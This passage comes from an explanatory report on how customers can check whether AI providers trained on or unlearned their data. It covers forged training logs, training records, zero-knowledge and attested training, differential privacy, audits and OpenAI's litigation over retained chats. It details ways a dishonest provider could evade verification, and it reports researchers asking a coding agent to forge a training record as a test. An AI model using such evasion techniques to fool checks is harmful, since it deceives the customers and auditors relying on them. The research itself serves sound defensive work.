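If training with or without an item can lead to nearly the same weights, a customer can't tell from the weights alone whether the item was used. A provider could even leave the model unchanged and claim to have unlearned the item.

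### Rebutting a customer's claim

The same ambiguity affects accusations based on membership inference. A provider can keep a log of its training run that lists the checkpoints and the batch used at each step. To check the log, a verifier repeats a step from checkpoint $w_t$ with batch $B_t$ and accepts it if the result $g(w_t, B_t)$ is close enough to the next checkpoint:

$$\|w_{t+1} - g(w_t, B_t)\| \le \gamma.$$

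Kong and colleagues show how a model's owner could use a forged log to dispute a correct accusation that the model was trained on a customer's item. The forged log replaces every batch that contained the item with a similar batch that did not. The owner presents the log as evidence that the model could have come from training without the item. This casts doubt on the customer's claim, though it doesn't prove that the owner never used the item.

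The team produced valid rebuttals for at least 98.8% of the items in a dataset of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a dataset of small photographs. They counted a rebuttal as valid if the forged model stayed close to the original and membership tests gave the same result for both models. They tried five tests, including LiRA, the likelihood-ratio test described earlier.

Forging fails for outliers because nothing else in the dataset can replace them. A provider may therefore find it harder to substitute for an unusual mathematical argument than for a routine business letter, although the experiments covered only images.

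### Catching a forged history

Forged logs work only if the verifier tolerates some error. Honest recomputation can also produce small errors, because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. A GPU may change that order from one run to the next to save time.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared honest errors with those of known forging methods on four models with about 1,600 to 5.7 million weights. An informed verifier would easily notice if a forger had replaced an entire batch, because the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two common number formats and about 100 times in a less precise one, bfloat16.

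Replacing a single item is harder to detect, because the rest of the batch stays the same. The error was sometimes nearly 100,000 times the honest level, but in bfloat16 it could be about equal to that level. The forger would also have to replace the item every time it appeared in training, and the error varied widely between steps.

A verifier can remove the ambiguity by using the original hardware and software and fixing the order of calculations. In the team's test on handwritten digits, honest recomputation under these conditions gave an error of exactly zero, so any difference would be suspicious. On a different type of GPU, the error rose to about $10^{-6}$. An error limit of $10^{-8}$ would then wrongly reject an honest provider, but raising it to $10^{-6}$ would make forgery easier.

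In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta and colleagues give conditions that prove a particular training step unforgeable and that a verifier can check quickly. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including some that earlier methods would have classed as forgeable. They also found that small errors grow during later training and produce noticeably different final models. They disagree with Thudi and colleagues mainly about whether a verifier should demand an exact match or allow a small error.

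Suliman and colleagues caution that the proof covers only existing forging methods. Infinitely many batches can produce the same gradient if their values may be any real numbers. Finding one made of valid examples, such as images with permitted pixel values, is much harder, and they suspect it may be computationally infeasible.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimate how rare suitable substitutes are. If an example has $d$ dimensions and the forger needs to match a gradient to within $\gamma$, the volume of suitable examples shrinks at least as fast as

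$$\gamma^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $r$ depends on the model and data. With $d = 20$ and $r = 2$, making the tolerance ten times stricter reduces this bound by a factor of a billion. A forger would therefore need highly unusual data, which an auditor might notice. However, the estimate describes random examples from a smooth distribution, and a real dataset may already contain a near copy of the deleted item.

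Exact recomputation shows that the recorded batches produced the recorded weights, but not that the provider chose those batches fairly. A provider could actually retrain the model on data selected to imitate the deleted items, and every step would pass with zero error.

### Unlearning as a fact about the process

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a claim about the procedure that produced the model. The provider has to use a procedure that removes an item's influence and give outsiders evidence that it did so. A customer therefore can't verify unlearning by prompting the model.

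A customer may want the provider to stop using their file, and may also want the model to no longer contain the information in it. Exact unlearning guarantees only the first. If a colleague's copy or a paraphrase remains in the training set, the provider can retrain without the customer's file and still produce a model that contains the same information. A deletion request should therefore cover derived data and known copies as well as the original file. Conversely, a model can fail the definition of exact unlearning even though nobody could recover anything about the file from it.

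*Forget Unlearning* argues that even correct retraining may not protect privacy when people react to earlier versions of a model. Suppose a model reveals that a patient has an inherited disease, and the patient's relatives respond by having their own records deleted. If the patient then asks for deletion too, retraining removes the patient's record, but the absence of the relatives' records could still reveal something about the patient.

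A provider can also keep the old weights after publishing a properly retrained model. Deleting the whole model, as regulators have sometimes ordered, avoids the question of whether an unlearning method worked, but outsiders still can't tell whether a copy exists.

### Proofs of unlearning

A provider can prove that it followed an unlearning procedure without revealing its data or weights by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals only that a statement is true. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes the first such system for unlearning. The system produces one proof for the original training, one for the unlearning, and one that the deleted item is no longer in the dataset.

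Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, present a more flexible design for exact unlearning. The provider first commits to the dataset, which means publishing a value that fixes the data without revealing it. It also commits to a bit $b_i$ for each item, with 1 meaning "use" and 0 meaning "remove". Each retraining step then uses the gradient

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i b_i}\sum_i b_i\,\nabla \ell(w, x_i),$$

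so an item with a bit of 0 contributes nothing. The proof covers this calculation, and the dataset itself never changes, which stops the provider from secretly adding substitutes.

To stop the provider from choosing convenient batches, the design selects them with a verifiable random function, which produces random numbers that others can check. If one of 1,024 items is deleted and each batch holds ten, a provider that chooses freely can pick from about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ batches. Verifiable random selection limits it to 103 batches in each pass through the data.

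Near copies of the deleted item remain a problem because random selection will eventually include them. Wang and colleagues add a proof that flags items whose gradients closely match the deleted item's. They do not settle what the provider should do with a flagged item, since it may belong to another customer who wants it kept.

The models in these experiments were tiny compared with commercial language models, which have billions of weights. One network had four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, with 32 connections between them. Proving one training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds on an ordinary computer, and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds. The proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a million steps would take about 11 days even for this network.

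Proofs of approximate unlearning work on larger models because they don't have to cover retraining. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that sends a model to people's phones, where each phone adapts it to its owner's private data. If the company later wants to remove some of its original training data, each phone must prove that it changed its model correctly. The customer's device therefore proves something to the provider, rather than the usual reverse.

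The company sends a list of weights to set to zero, and the phone adjusts the remaining weights to preserve what it learned from its owner. For an image-recognition model, generating the proof took about two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory, and the proof was about 400 megabytes. The unlearned model kept about 99% of its accuracy on the owner's data. The unlearning method recovered about 70% of the original accuracy on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights.

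The proof shows that the phone removed the listed weights and made the prescribed adjustment, but not that those weights held all the unwanted information. Its value therefore depends on separate evidence that the method works.

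## Can a record of training prove that your data was left out?

If the finished weights can't show whether a provider trained on a file, the evidence has to come from the training itself. A training record is a cryptographically bound log of a training run that another party can check. It can support an exclusion proof, which is evidence that the provider did not use a given item in that run. Researchers have shown that exclusion proofs can work for exact text, in models of up to about two billion parameters. An exclusion proof does not cover training that the provider left out of the record, and it does not rule out training on a paraphrase of the item.

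### Commit first, replay later

Before training starts, the provider publishes hashes of its dataset and of the starting weights $w_0$. After each step it adds an entry that depends on the previous entry, the batch $B_t$ and the new weights:

$$c_{t+1} = H\big(c_t \,\|\, H(B_t) \,\|\, H(w_{t+1})\big).$$

If someone later changed an entry, every entry after it would change too. A verifier then repeats some of the training steps, as with the logs a provider might use to rebut a membership test.

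Suppose the provider trains on a batch that contains a customer's draft but records a batch without it. Repeating the training step with the recorded batch gives different weights, so the record fails the check.

The provider must also show that the draft is missing from the recorded data, ideally without revealing that data. One standard method is to commit to a sorted list of hashes. If the draft's hash is 4195, the provider shows that 4187 and 4203 are neighbours in the list, so 4195 isn't in it. The customer learns only those two hashes. This proves the draft was left out only if the list covers everything that went into the run, and the replayed steps are the evidence for that.

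### Two early versions

Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of evidence in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. The trainer saves checkpoints of the model's weights during training, and the verifier replays the training between some of them. The method has had two main problems. If the verifier allows for rounding errors, a provider can sometimes pass with a forged history, as the work on disputed membership claims showed. Saving checkpoints so often also takes a lot of storage, which Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, consider impractical at scale. One checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 gigabytes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. At that size, saving one at every step of a million-step run would take about 810 petabytes.

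*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a test that needs less computation. A language model briefly overfits to text it has just seen, so its loss on recent batches dips and then rises again. A verifier can check whether these dips match the training order the provider reported.

These dips are good evidence that the provider used the data it declared, but poor evidence that it used nothing else, because extra data can leave the expected dips in place. Liu and Sharma found that the test often missed added data, which is the failure a customer cares about most.

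### How Training Witnesses works

Liu and Sharma designed their system, released in September 2026, to detect additions as well. They assume that the trainer is dishonest and controls the training script, the data, the memory and the storage. A checking program runs beside the training software and handles each update as follows:

1. It records a short summary of the current weights, a hash of the optimizer state (running averages that the training software uses to size each update) and hashes of the batch.
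2. The trainer performs the update, and the program records the same information about the result.
3. The program makes a pseudorandom draw that depends on everything recorded so far. With a chosen probability, 1% in the main tests, it selects the step for a check.
4. For a selected step, it repeats the declared update from the earlier state and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry with a key that it then discards, so that nobody can sign a different version later.

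The order matters because the trainer has to commit to a result before learning whether the program will check it. The checking program also generates a single-use random number for each run. The verifier allows only one attempt per number and counts an abandoned run as a failure. Without these rules, a provider could restart training until the random checks missed its false steps.

The program has to summarise the weights at every step, so the summary must be quick to compute. For each row of weights $\theta$, it records the projection

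$$r = \theta Q,$$

where $Q$ is a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns than the row has weights. In a toy example, the row is $(0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.1)$ and $Q$ has the single column $(\tfrac23,\ \tfrac23,\ \tfrac13)$, which gives a sketch of 0.5. Changing any one weight changes the sketch. To keep it at 0.5, a cheat has to change at least two weights, for example by raising the first by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1. With $l$ columns, a hidden change has to touch at least $l+1$ weights in a row. Anyone who later receives the final model can compute the same sketch and look for it in the record.

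The data hashes work on overlapping windows of $L$ tokens. For tokens $d_1, d_2, \dots$, the first window's hash is

$$h_1 = d_1a^{L-1} + d_2a^{L-2} + \dots + d_L \pmod p,$$

where $a$ is a fixed number and $p$ a large prime. The published code example uses windows of 32 tokens, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens produces 2,017 hashes. To query the record, a customer splits a document into tokens as the provider did, hashes its windows and searches for them. A match is evidence of inclusion. If no window matches, and the record passes its other checks, the customer has evidence that the declared run did not use the text word for word.

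This type of hash is fast because the program can compute each hash from the previous one, but that also makes it bad at keeping text secret. With $a = 10$ and three-token windows, the tokens 4, 1, 7, 2 produce the hashes 417 and 172. Since $172 - 10 \times 417 = 2 - 4 \times 1000$, anyone who sees both hashes can work out that the first token was 4 and the last was 2. The same subtraction works on real text if $p$ is large enough. A provider that trains on some customers' conversations therefore couldn't safely publish the hashes to reassure its other customers.

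The system's public leaderboard stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, which can test whether a hash is present but does not keep their order. The filter sometimes reports an absent hash as present, but never the reverse, so a customer can rely more on "absent" than on "present".

The system also has to stop the trainer from hiding data inside the update program. An update program with a customer's files built into it could train on them while the record listed only harmless batches. The system extracts the compiled update program, measures its size, and replays exactly that program during checks.

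### What checking 1% of steps can catch

If the program checks each step independently with probability $p_{\text{check}}$ and always recognises a false step when it checks one, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ false steps is

$$1 - (1 - p_{\text{check}})^k.$$

At 1%, this gives:

| False steps | Chance of catching the provider |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
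| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Random checks are good at exposing large-scale cheating but can easily miss the use of a single document. A draft that appears in one batch creates only one false step in the training record, and the checking program would have to repeat 95% of the training to have a 95% chance of catching it.

One false step can also hold many customers' data. If a batch contains four million tokens and a typical conversation has 2,000, the provider could put 2,000 conversations into one false step and still escape detection 99% of the time. If it used 600,000 conversations, it would need 300 false steps and would probably be caught.

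The formal guarantee is weaker than this simple calculation suggests. If a trainer alters the weights in a way that the sketch misses, the proof relies only on the program comparing one randomly chosen weight during a check. If the hidden change affects 1,000 of two billion weights, the guaranteed chance of detection is $0.01 \times 1{,}000 / (2 \times 10^9)$, or five in a billion, per step.

Such changes seem hard to exploit in practice. Ordinary training on a hidden batch also changes the optimizer state, which the program compares in full, so the 1% figure is more realistic for that kind of cheating. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model with 100 million parameters by moving its weights only in directions that the sketch should miss. The sketch still detected every altered model they plotted, because computer arithmetic is not exact.

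The main experiments tested the system on training data in which sequences had been replaced, added or removed. It caught almost all tampering on a scale that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. The detection rates closely matched the theory, which also predicts that the system would usually miss tampering on a much smaller scale.

The tests covered models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On two H100 GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory, so a 30-day run would take up to about 36 days. In a small test, the system did not change the training loss at all. Checking the record needs only one processor core and a fixed amount of memory, however long the record is. These are good results, but large commercial runs use thousands of GPUs.

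### Who can check the record, and whose code does the checking?

The verifier needs the training record, the initial weights and optimizer state, and the final weights. An open project can easily provide these. Liu and Sharma say their method can certify nothing about a model that customers can reach only through an API, because nobody outside the provider can match the record to the model.

A provider that keeps its model's weights private could share them with an auditor in confidence. The auditor would also need evidence that the public service runs the same model, which remote attestation might provide.

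A harder problem is that the program that makes the random draw and signs the record runs on the provider's machine. If the provider extracted the program's secrets, it could sign entries for training that never happened. The practical version of the system protects these secrets with obfuscated code, which is scrambled so that the provider can run it but should not be able to understand or alter it. Liu and Sharma acknowledge that relying on this obfuscation is an engineering assumption. Their program also shares a Python process with the trainer's code, and they describe the protection within that process as "best-effort".

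The researchers gave the software to Kimi K3, an AI model working as a coding agent, and asked it to produce a valid but false record. It failed after eight hours. This shows the obvious attacks don't work, but a large AI company could put skilled engineers on the problem for months. The formal proofs assume a stronger alternative, in which the checking program produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly.

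### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof of training needs neither the sampling nor the obfuscated code. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues) first defined the idea. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing schemes prove that the final model came from repeatedly applying the training procedure to a committed dataset, starting from a given random seed. A single false step would make the proof fail, except with negligible probability.

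The difficulty is the amount of computation, because a proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using exact arithmetic that runs slowly on AI chips. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that for one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, the proving software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The software fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only by handling one layer at a time.

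Progress has been quick since the first schemes, which worked on simple statistical models. *zkDL* (2023) extended the method to deep learning, and its proofs took under a second per update for networks of about 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per training step for an image-recognition network.

The largest proofs now cover LoRA fine-tuning, in which most weights stay fixed. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles models of up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at 122 to 249 seconds per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take about 29 days to prove on one GPU. Nobody has come close to proving the full training of a leading language model.

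*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds rules about which data the provider may use. The proof fails if the provider swaps in a forbidden item, skips an update or exceeds a quota. A business might want a rule that bars all data from business accounts. The proof would apply that rule using the data's labels, so someone would still have to check that the provider had labelled its data honestly.

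As *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* points out, these proofs also usually reveal how the provider trains its models, and companies often keep that secret. Most also prove a version of the calculation with simplified numbers, because GPUs round in ways that are awkward to express in a proof.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would avoid both problems. The provider would commit to intermediate results during training and later prove only randomly selected parts, using the GPU's actual arithmetic and keeping the model's design private. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, which is one of the most likely uses of customer conversations.

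Liang and colleagues prove something much smaller, a model's loss on a given text. The provider commits to a model, an auditor then chooses the text, and the provider proves the loss without revealing the weights. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The proof doesn't show how the provider trained the model, but it would let a customer run a membership test on a closed model without trusting the provider's arithmetic. An auditor could also use it to rank planted canaries.

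### Training inside protected hardware

Attested training is much faster, because the hardware certifies which program ran instead of proving each calculation. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a TEE on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 runs the training. The signed report covers the dataset, the settings, the model's design and the finished weights.

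Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so a dishonest host could change a file on disk after the program had hashed it. The program therefore hashes each record at the moment it reads it. Training reads records in random order, and an ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result each time. The system multiplies the hashes instead:

$$M = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \pmod q,$$

where $d_i$ is record number $i$ and $q$ is a large prime. If three records had hashes 3, 5 and 7 and $q$ were 11, the result would be 6 in any order. Including the record's number lets a verifier detect a host that returns the wrong record.

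The extra work made training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) take 5.6% longer and fine-tuning models of up to 8 billion parameters take at most 2.3% longer. These figures don't include the normal overhead of using a TEE.

A single number $M$ can't prove that a customer's data was left out, because it doesn't show which records went into it. But the design makes it easy to add new checks. For example, a provider could search for the customer's text inside the same protected environment and attest that the search found nothing.

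Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, although an AI provider that owns the hardware is well placed to use both. They also leave training across many machines to future work.

| Approach | Largest test | Added cost | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion parameters, two GPUs | Up to 19% more time | Obfuscated code on the trainer's machine |
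| Zero-knowledge fine-tuning, Liao and colleagues | 13 billion parameters, LoRA only | About 1,000 times the training step | Standard cryptography |
| Attested training, Chantasantitam and colleagues | 124 million parameters for full training, 8 billion for fine-tuning | Up to 5.6%, plus the cost of a TEE | The chip makers and the machine's physical security |
| Sampled proofs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Not yet built | 2–10%, estimated | Cryptography and an auditor's device on the network |

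Attested fine-tuning looks like the most practical of these options for a customer today, because the tools already exist and fine-tuning is a stage where a provider would naturally use customer conversations.

### Undeclared runs

Each training record covers only one run, so it can't prove that a provider kept a promise never to train on a customer's files. Even with a flawless record of the run behind its newest public model, the provider could have trained another model on those files the week before and kept no record.

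A customer who asks only about the public model can ignore the provider's other training runs unless they influenced that model, for example by generating its training examples. Checking the provider's whole promise requires an account of all its computing.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want an auditor to install devices that record traffic between the provider's machines, because a provider that makes all its own commitments could invent a consistent record of training that never happened. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network taps. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to verify that a data centre is not training a frontier model, but fine-tuning a model on one company's documents takes far less computing and would be much easier to miss.

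### Derived data

Hashes match only exact text. With 32-token windows, changing every 32nd token breaks every match, so editing about 3% of a document can make it look absent. A paraphrase of the document, or a set of practice problems based on it, would normally share no window that long with it. The exclusion proof would still pass, because the original wording was left out.

Shorter windows would detect more edited copies but also match unrelated text. Many unrelated documents share five tokens in a row, but very few share 32 unless one quotes the other or both use the same standard wording.

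A better remedy is to extend the record back to the point where the data came in. Chantasantitam and colleagues can attest that a particular program produced one dataset from another, and can link such statements together. If every dataset in the chain had an attested source, a customer could search the original inputs instead of the processed ones. The chain would have to include the conversations given to any model that wrote synthetic examples, and the ratings used for reinforcement learning. A single unexplained file would break the chain, and nobody has shown that a commercial provider could keep a history this complete.

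### Tainted starting weights

A provider could also train secretly on a customer's data and then use the resulting model as the starting point for a declared run. Every recorded step would be genuine, and replaying them all would not reveal the secret training, because it happened before the record began.

Liu and Sharma make no claim about this attack. To support fine-tuning, they allow any starting weights and assume that the verifier, who has a copy, would notice a large amount of hidden information. That seems optimistic, since nobody can find a document in billions of weights by looking at them. An auditor could run membership tests on the starting model, but these often miss text that appeared only once in its training data.

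A training record can rule out earlier training on your data if it starts from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a public seed, because random numbers contain no customer data. A fine-tuned model then needs a record of every earlier stage as well as its own training. A provider that has been improving a model for years may have no records of those earlier stages and no practical way to create them.

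### Honest training on chosen data

A record can be correct in every detail and still mislead the person who checks it. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) study audits that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy. They choose training data that makes an honestly trained model pass the audit, without changing the cryptography or the training procedure. One of their models scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on new examples from the same source. Six of the nine published audit schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

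The attack depends on the provider knowing the test in advance. The proposed solution is to have the provider commit to its model first, and then to test that model only on fresh data that is independent of the model and its training set.

A provider can undermine a proof of exclusion by rewriting the customer's conversations before it commits to the training set. The customer can keep secret which conversations they will ask about, but this doesn't help if the provider rewrites all of them. Planted facts that survive rewriting would be a useful second test, because the provider wouldn't know which facts to remove.

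### Would the model have been different without the data?

Some customers care more about what the model gained from their data than about whether the data was in the training set. Measuring this normally requires retraining the model without the data. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes a way to predict the result without retraining.

The method gives each training example $i$ a number $w_i$, where 0 means that training uses the example fully and 1 means that it ignores it. Some measurement of the final model, such as the probability that it writes a certain proof, then becomes a function $f(w)$. Near $w = 0$, a series approximates it:

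$$f(w) \approx f(0) + \sum_i a_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} b_{ij} w_i w_j + \dots$$

Setting $w_i$ to 1 for the customer's documents gives the prediction. A large dataset has too many coefficients to store, since a trillion examples would have about $10^{24}$ pairs. Gunn instead computes a limited number of random combinations of the coefficients during training and uses those to estimate the sum.

For a prediction error of $\varepsilon$, the compute and storage needed for training grow roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. An error of 0.1 would therefore multiply them by about 100, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The proof also relies on the terms of the series shrinking quickly, which Gunn tested only on microgpt, a tiny language model.

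Liu and Sharma cite this work among the newer ways to summarise a model's training, but it can't prove that a customer's documents were left out. Someone has to find the documents in the training data before estimating what would happen without them. If the provider has hidden them, they can't be removed from the calculation. For an honest provider in a dispute like Buckmaster's, though, the method could help by estimating what would have happened without the documents. Ordinary membership tests are hard to interpret because they lack that comparison.

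### Limiting what any record can do

Differential privacy takes a different approach, by letting the provider train on the data while limiting how much any one record can affect the model. In each step, the training software shrinks every example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise $z$:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + z\right).$$

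An unusual document that would have pushed the weights 50 times as hard as the limit allows now pushes them no harder than any other, and the noise helps to hide its effect. The guarantee has the same form as the one for certified unlearning. It limits every possible membership test, including tests that nobody has invented yet and tests that use the full weights:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

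If we ignore the small term $\delta$, a test with a 1% false positive rate can detect at most 1.1% of training records when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and at most 2.7% when $\varepsilon = 1$. When $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is above 100%, so the formula doesn't restrict what that test can detect. A provider that advertises differential privacy without stating $\varepsilon$ therefore guarantees very little.

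The unit of protection matters just as much. If the guarantee covers single conversations with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a customer with 100 conversations gets an overall $\varepsilon$ of 10, which is almost no guarantee. To avoid this, the provider would need to treat everything from one customer as one record.

Differential privacy applied to a customer's whole account can protect an idea as well as its wording. Suppose a model trained without a mathematician's account would have a 10% chance of finding a certain proof. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for the whole account, training on the account could raise that chance to at most about 11%. An exclusion proof based on hashes gives no such limit. Differential privacy also makes the model less accurate, because noise strong enough to hide one customer's contribution hides some of what the model should learn.

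A customer can't see whether the provider shortened the gradients and added the noise, so this too needs a proof. Xia and colleagues report that a system called VeriDP proves both steps for models of up to 11.2 million parameters, taking 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core. At 8.5 seconds each, a million examples would take 98 days. An earlier system could take around 100 hours on a standard set of small photographs, according to Liang and colleagues. Luck and colleagues also include a scheme for certifying differentially private training in their list of schemes that don't resist forged data.

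A valid proof of differentially private training would not verify a promise not to train on the data, because the provider may still have used it. The proof also covers only the declared training run. If the starting weights came from ordinary training on the customer's files, adding noise afterwards would not remove what the model had already learned. If the provider first turned one conversation into 1,000 practice problems and counted each as a separate record, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per record would weaken to $\varepsilon = 100$ for the whole conversation.

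## What do audits, laws and courts add?

An auditor can read a provider's internal files, a regulator can demand its documents, and a court can make its engineers testify under oath, none of which a remote customer can do. Regulators have used these powers to expose broken deletion promises that outside tests would probably have missed. But even a court mostly searches the systems the provider discloses, so the main protection against a deceitful provider is the penalty for lying.

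### What a SOC 2 report tests

Business customers who ask a provider for evidence often receive a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the company's controls. A control is a procedure that helps the company keep its commitments, such as a script that deletes logs after 30 days. A Type I report assesses whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the accountant gives an opinion on both the design of the controls and how well they worked over a period of time, according to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). That period is at least three months, and typically six to twelve, according to arc42's *SOC 2*.

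Linford & Co's *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports* lists five subjects that a report can cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required. A customer with an unpublished proof should check that the report covers confidentiality, because the privacy criteria concern personal information.

Suppose a provider runs a job every night that deletes old logs. The auditor reads the script, picks 25 nights from the year and checks that the job finished on each. If the job failed on a fraction $p$ of nights, the chance that the sample misses every failure is about $(1-p)^{25}$, which is 78% for $p = 1\%$. An auditor who finds no failures can be 95% confident only that the job failed on fewer than about 11% of nights.

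The main weakness is that the auditor tests the deletion job but does not look for copies of the data, and a larger sample would not fix this. If an engineer had exported the logs to a research folder, the job would still succeed every night, and the auditor would correctly report that it worked. The provider also writes the description of the system being audited and could leave out its training cluster, so customers should read the audit's scope before the auditor's opinion.

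The report also describes a period that has ended. Providers often cover the months since then with a "bridge letter", which is their own statement that nothing important has changed.

### The right to send an auditor

Some customers can go further and inspect the provider themselves, or send someone to do it. Their rights come from different places:

| Basis | Who can use it | What it allows | Main limit |
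|---|---|---|---|
| Article 28 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Businesses whose provider processes personal data for them | Information, audits and inspections | Covers only personal data |
| DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, for critical or important services | Access, inspection and copies of relevant documents | The parties can agree on substitutes if an inspection would affect other customers |
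| A negotiated clause | Customers with enough bargaining power | Whatever the contract states | The provider can refuse to sign |

A contract may let the provider answer an audit request with its latest SOC 2 report, which gives the customer no new kind of evidence. An audit clause meant to test a promise not to train on customer data would need to be more specific. It could let an independent auditor see a list of all training runs, read the code that filters out business accounts, and search the training datasets for the customer's text.

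Such a search would find an exact copy of a planted canary even if the model had not memorised it. It would miss derived data and any dataset the provider did not hand over.

### The court order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and some of it might have been in chats that users had deleted. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

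OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, said that the court's preservation order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers using ZDR endpoints. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had no stored prompts or answers from them to preserve.

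OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein left it in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The parties negotiated this ending and the court approved it on 9 October, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI would continue to preserve the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also had to keep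 saving outputs from accounts that the parties had agreed on.

In October 2025 OpenAI said that it still held limited user data from April to September, and that only a small legal and security team could access it. The data probably goes back to April because of the 30-day delay, since chats deleted in mid-April would still have been on OpenAI's servers when Wang issued the order.

Users could not have discovered the change from their accounts, because a deleted chat disappeared from view whether or not OpenAI kept a copy. They could learn of it only because the order was public and OpenAI wrote about it. The episode is also a good reason to prefer ZDR to deletion on request, since a court can stop a provider from deleting stored text but a preservation order can't preserve text that was never stored.

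### Searching the training data

Lawsuits have also given outsiders direct access to OpenAI's training data. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, OpenAI let the news organisations suing it search its datasets. In a court filing, the news organisations said that they lost many hours of access to nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software. This is one side's account of the dispute, but it shows how much an inspection depends on the cooperation of the company being inspected.

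In a parallel case, OpenAI agreed to let representatives of several authors, including Sarah Silverman, view its training data, but only on an offline computer in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters. Futurism describes this as the first time OpenAI had let an outside party see the data.

Searching the training data for a known article is much more direct than testing whether a model has memorised it. A customer who suspected that a provider had trained on a private draft would want to do the same search. But a plaintiff in a US federal court generally has to make a plausible claim before discovery begins, and a customer may need discovery to find the evidence for one. A planted canary that ranks near the top in a new model could provide that evidence without discovery.

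Court access also reduces the privacy of people outside the case. In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, a sampling order required OpenAI to draw two random samples from the preserved consumer logs, including users' prompts. The samples covered conversations between 14 April and 14 May 2025 from users whom OpenAI believed to be in the United States. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce another 88 million output logs, which dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* shows that the litigation was still going on in October 2026.

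### Amazon's incomplete deletions

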